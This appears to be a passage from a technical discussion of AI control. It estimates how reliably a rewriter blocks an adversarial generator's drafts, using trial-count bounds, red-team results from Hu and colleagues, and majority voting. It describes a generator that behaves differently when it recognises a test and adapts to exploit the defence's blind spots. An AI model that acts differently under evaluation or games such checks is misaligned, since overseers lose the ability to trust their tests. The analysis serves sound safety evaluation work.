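If a rewriter passes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. After 3,000 such trials, the rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day for a service that sends a million answers a day. These estimates hold only if the trials differ substantially from each other, because 300 versions of the same ten drafts provide little more evidence than the ten drafts alone.

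The bound also holds only if future drafts come from the same mix as the test drafts, so it no longer applies when the generator adapts. If the rewriter always misses one kind of draft, and that kind makes up one draft in a thousand, a 300-draft test has a 74% chance of including none. The generator may later write almost only that kind. The triage form's 5-bit limit holds for any mix of drafts because it comes from counting the possible outputs.

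Freezing the generator helps because it can no longer learn from the rewriter's mistakes, but it could still write differently when it recognises a test. Anwar and colleagues warn that anything present in deployment but missing from the test could trigger a change in behaviour.

Hu and colleagues' agent had no failures in 232 fixed tests, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.3%. When they adapted the tests to their own design, the agent failed 11 out of 232 times, or 4.7%, which is above that bound. Results from red teams, who try to break a system, depend strongly on how much effort they put into the attack.

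Hu and colleagues then reran each of the 11 failed cases five times and saw no failures in the 55 runs. They concluded that the failures were random, which seems right, since a fixed weakness in those cases would have shown up again. But the reruns don't rule out a failure rate as high as the original 4.7%, because zero failures in 55 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.5% (3/55).

One suggested defense is to run the system several times and take a vote. If each of three runs failed 4.7% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would fail about 0.65% of the time, but the system would use three times the compute. A generator that adapted to the vote would look for drafts that make the runs fail together.
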